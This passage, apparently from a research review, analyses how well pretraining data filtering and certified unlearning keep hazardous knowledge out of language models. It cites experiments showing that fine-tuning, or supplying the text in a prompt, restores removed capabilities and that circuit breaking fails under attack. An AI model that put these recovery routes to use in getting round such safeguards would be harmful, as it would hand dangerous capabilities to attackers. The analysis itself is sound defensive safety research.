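One surviving sentence that gives the year raises $I(Y;R)$ from zero to the full entropy of $Y$. If at least one such sentence survives with probability $p$, whatever the value of $Y$, the weights hold at most $p\,H(Y)$ bits about $Y$ on average. If a fact appears in 20 documents and the filter misses each one independently 5% of the time, $p$ is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. With the same 20 documents, certifying at most 0.08 bits about a balanced yes/no fact would require a miss rate of about 0.4% or lower. Even then, the model could hold the whole fact in 8% of cases, because the 0.08 bits is an average.

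Misses also tend to cluster. A list of English keywords, for example, could let through every document in another language.

Published error rates are far above 0.4%. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and filtered individual tokens (words or word fragments) as well as whole documents. Their best token classifier had an error rate of 11%, counting both missed medical tokens and non-medical tokens removed, and they scored it against noisy, automatically generated labels. When they added random errors to the classifier's output, filtering became much less effective, and the first few errors had the largest effect. A stricter threshold made up for a poor classifier but also removed more non-medical text.

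A model can learn a surprising amount from very little data. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents. They worry that sufficiently large models could learn dangerous capabilities from the few samples that filtering misses.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports a possible case of this in biology. It examined Evo2-7B, a model of genetic sequences whose developers had filtered its training data. A linear probe trained on only 37 examples predicted the virulence of influenza A viruses from the model's activations, and did 77% better than with activations from an ordinary language model. Evo2-7B therefore still contained information about virulence despite the filtering, though the probe can't show whether the model learned it from sequences the filter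 missed or from biology in general.

### What filtering has achieved

The largest open experiment is *Deep Ignorance*, in which EleutherAI and its partners trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which another model had compiled from 24,453 papers on biological threats. The strong version removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A weaker version used a trained classifier to review the documents flagged in the final phase, and removed only 5.0% of that phase's documents. These percentages don't measure how many hazardous documents remained.

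The unfiltered model scored about 50% on the WMDP biology questions, but always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46%. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a version in which the model judges each answer separately. The filtered models scored at chance on that version. On multiple choice, they scored above chance but below the unfiltered model. Their general abilities showed no clear loss.

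Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, token filtering left a model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. The fraction was about 1/30 for document filtering. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams.

They also fitted linear probes to distinguish medical tokens from others. The probes did only marginally worse on filtered models than on an unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as the models grew. So activations can reveal a text's subject even when the training data left out most text on that subject. This is the mismatch that undermines the residuals of Goel and colleagues.

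The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. It lists high costs and errors among the difficulties of filtering.

### How much fine-tuning it resists

EleutherAI's filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens about the removed subject, over ten times as much as the best methods applied after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not raise their scores. The inequality predicts this result when knowledge is absent, and Deeb and Roger's retraining test relies on the same reasoning. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's activations on harmful text, quickly stopped working under the same treatment.

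The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing time, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

Other experiments found much less resistance. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical 20% of the training text and counted how many tokens of medical papers it took to bring each model's loss on such papers down to that of an unfiltered model.

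| Millions of tokens needed | 113 million parameters | 521 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel. The contrast with 305 million is less stark than it looks, because a model can probably lower its average loss on medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, without learning many of the facts a quiz would test. But an attacker may need less knowledge than a quiz tests.

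The last row is Glarou and Jaggi's own method. Every 50 steps of pretraining, they take one step that makes some of the removed documents less likely. This makes the model far harder to retrain, but the zero bound no longer holds because the weights now depend on the removed documents. A model trained to assign low probability to "founded in 1948" differs from one trained to assign low probability to "founded in 1949", and a reader could in principle use the difference to infer the year in the removed document.

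*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters on the virus families removed from their pretraining data restored almost all of the lost performance. Larger models needed more computing power to reach this recovery.

Rosati and colleagues prove that no amount of missing information guarantees slow relearning. In their simplest example, a model multiplies its input, either +1 or −1, by a weight of zero, so its output reveals nothing about the correct answer, which is the input itself. A single training step sets the weight to 1 and makes every answer right. They also re-examined the *Deep Ignorance* models. Different weights can compute the same function but respond differently to fine-tuning. After a change to the weights that preserves the function and takes little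 compute, the filtered model's advantage in their tests could disappear or even reverse. The zero bound on what the released weights contain still holds, but it can't be used to predict how long an attack will take.

### Text supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous text that someone gives it. If a prompt $C$ states the answer, then $I(Y;\theta,C)$ equals the entropy of $Y$ even though $I(Y;\theta)$ is zero. The model only needs to be able to read the prompt, and it learned to read from the data that remained after filtering.

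EleutherAI and its partners tested this with 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, written to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A search tool that fetches such papers would have the same effect. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but every combination of defences failed when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

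The researchers point out that someone with a search tool could read the papers directly, so the model may add little. That argument is reasonable for a single fact in an abstract, but less convincing for a task that requires combining many papers, which a capable model might do much better than the person asking.

### Certified unlearning

Filtering doesn't help a developer who has already trained on the material. Certified unlearning is meant to give such a developer a proof. In the usual definition, which *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) sets out, $A$ is the training algorithm, $D$ the full dataset, $M$ the part to forget and $U$ the unlearning algorithm. Unlearning is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-certified if, for every set $\mathcal T$ of possible models,

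$$\Pr[U(A(D),M)\in\mathcal T]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D\setminus M)\in\mathcal T]+\delta,$$

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. So the definition compares two distributions over weights, one produced by unlearning and one by retraining without $M$. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ near zero, nobody could reliably tell which of the two a given model came from.

When $\delta=0$, this yields an upper bound on information. Suppose the two versions of the founding year appear only in $M$. Both unlearned models are then within a factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ of the same retrained distribution, and so within $e^{2\varepsilon}$ of each other. A reader with full access to the weights can name the right year with probability at most

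$$\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{1+e^{2\varepsilon}}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.1$ that is 55%, and the weights hold at most about 0.007 bits. For $\varepsilon=1$ it is 88%, and for $\varepsilon=5$ it is over 99.99%, which is effectively no protection. Like the bound from filtering, this bound covers every prompt and any later training that adds no information about the fact, but it does not cover facts that the retained data imply.

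The guarantee depends on random noise. Without it, training with and without $M$ would give two fixed sets of weights that anyone could tell apart. The original method adds the noise to the loss function. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) describes two newer methods. Model clipping adds noise at every step while keeping the weights within a fixed radius, then fine-tunes on the retain set without noise. Rewind-to-delete adds noise once, at the end.

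The noise has to be large compared with the distance that $M$ could have moved the weights. By the standard formula for Gaussian noise, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.00001$ require adding noise to every weight with a standard deviation of about 4.8 times that distance. In a model with 7 billion weights, the noise would move the model about 400,000 times as far as forgetting the data would, which could ruin the model.

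The distance is also hard to bound. Most proofs assume a convex loss, which has no separate valleys for training to fall into, but the loss of a neural network isn't convex. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) reduces the noise by using the distance between the two actual starting points instead of a worst case. In practice it estimates that distance, so the certificate holds only if the estimate is large enough. Xu, Ni and colleagues write in *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) that no existing method offers guarantees for language models with billions of parameters.

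### An audit that can refute a guarantee

Sarmasarkar and colleagues built a test for such claims. They divide some of the data into batches and, in each run, randomly pick half of them. The algorithm under test trains a model on those batches and the retained data, then unlearns the batches. An auditor examines the resulting model and guesses which batches were picked. If unlearning were perfect, the auditor could only guess at random, so doing better than chance over many runs gives a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, here with 95% confidence.

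The clearest result is for a method based on the curvature of the loss, which has a proof of certification for convex losses. On a small image classifier, whose loss is not convex, the audit showed that $\varepsilon$ was at least 142.5. The audit's lower bounds were smaller for two methods that have no guarantee, at 81.5 for fine-tuning on the retain set and 79.5 for gradient ascent. The audit can therefore expose a certificate whose assumptions do not hold.

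A low score is harder to interpret. Gradient ascent scored only 0.17 on a model of Shakespeare's plays, although it also has no guarantee there. Model clipping scored about zero at every setting, including a target $\varepsilon$ of 100,000, where the formal guarantee is meaningless. Model clipping may unlearn much better than its proof requires, or the auditor may have been too weak to detect what remained. Sarmasarkar and colleagues raise this question too.

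The design of that test also capped the bound it could produce. There are only 20 ways to choose half of the six batches, and by the paper's formula, correct guesses in all 100 runs would have given a bound of only about 3.2. The test therefore could not have distinguished a true $\varepsilon$ of 5 from one of 100,000. Calibrating the auditor took another 50 runs for each of the 20 choices, or 1,000 rounds of training and unlearning, which would be infeasible for a large language model.

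### A bound computed from output probabilities

Xu and colleagues avoid both the noise and the critic by choosing an easier quantity to bound. Anyone running a language model can read its next-word probabilities directly instead of estimating them from samples.

They take a batch of retained text and a batch of text to forget, and average the model's next-word probabilities at each position $t$. Let $p^r_t$ be the average over the retained texts and $p^d_t$ the average over both batches together. A fair coin $Z$ decides which of the two distributions supplies a word $X$ at a random position. The information that the word and its position give about the coin is

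$$I(X;Z)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{JSD}\big(p^d_t,p^r_t\big),$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. Training minimises this quantity, plus a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on retained text. In bits, anyone guessing the coin from the word is right with probability at most

$$1-H_2^{-1}(1-I),$$

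where $H_2^{-1}$ gives the error rate below one half. At 0.08 bits the limit is 66.5%, the same figure that Fano's inequality gave for a balanced yes/no fact.

This is a true upper bound, but on a narrow task in which the guesser sees one word and not the text that led to it. Suppose the texts to forget give one person's birth year as 1948 and another's as 1975, and the retained texts give the same two years for two other people. A model that recites all four correctly has identical averages for both batches, so the information is exactly zero even though the model has forgotten nothing.

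The share of forgotten text in the combined batch also limits the information. If that share is a tenth, the information can't exceed about 0.05 bits, even when the model recites the forgotten text perfectly and the two batches have no words in common. An auditor who set a threshold of 0.08 bits would then pass every model.

Xu and colleagues also prove a bound for a single forgotten text, aimed at detectors that look for suspiciously low loss. The text's loss changes by at most $\frac{2\sqrt2}{\gamma(1-\alpha)}\sqrt I$ when a retained text replaces its context. Here $I$ is in nats, $\alpha$ is the retained share, and $\gamma$ is the lowest probability the model assigns to any word of the forgotten text in either context. Unlikely words in real text make $\gamma$ small. If $\gamma$ is 0.001 and the retained and forgotten shares are equal, the bound guarantees a change below 0.1 nats only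 if $I$ is under about $3\times10^{-10}$ nats.

For large, mixed collections, they recommend also averaging over positions, which makes training more stable. By the data processing inequality, this pooled value is a lower bound on the original, so a small pooled value doesn't establish the small $I$ that the theorem for whole texts requires. It supports only a weaker guarantee about individual words.

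In experiments, a loss-based detector behaved almost the same on the unlearned GPT-2 Large as on a version fine-tuned without the forgotten text, which is good evidence that the unlearning holds up against this kind of detector. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Forgetting-MarI* reports extending the experiments to models with up to 8 billion parameters and describes the bound as covering the forgotten data's "residual influence in the unlearned models".

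That wording is too broad for a bound on output probabilities. Such a bound doesn't limit what the weights hold, and in the RMU models much of the knowledge remained in the weights even though the outputs revealed almost nothing. The bound also doesn't cover relearning, because an attacker who fine-tunes the model changes the probabilities used to calculate it.

The method is also designed to keep whatever the retained data support. Xu and colleagues give the example of two newspapers reporting the same event, where the developer may use only one of the articles. The model should lose the other article's phrasing but keep the facts they share. That is the right goal for copyright. But if the shared fact is a step in making a pathogen, and a retained textbook contains it, the method is designed to let the model keep it.
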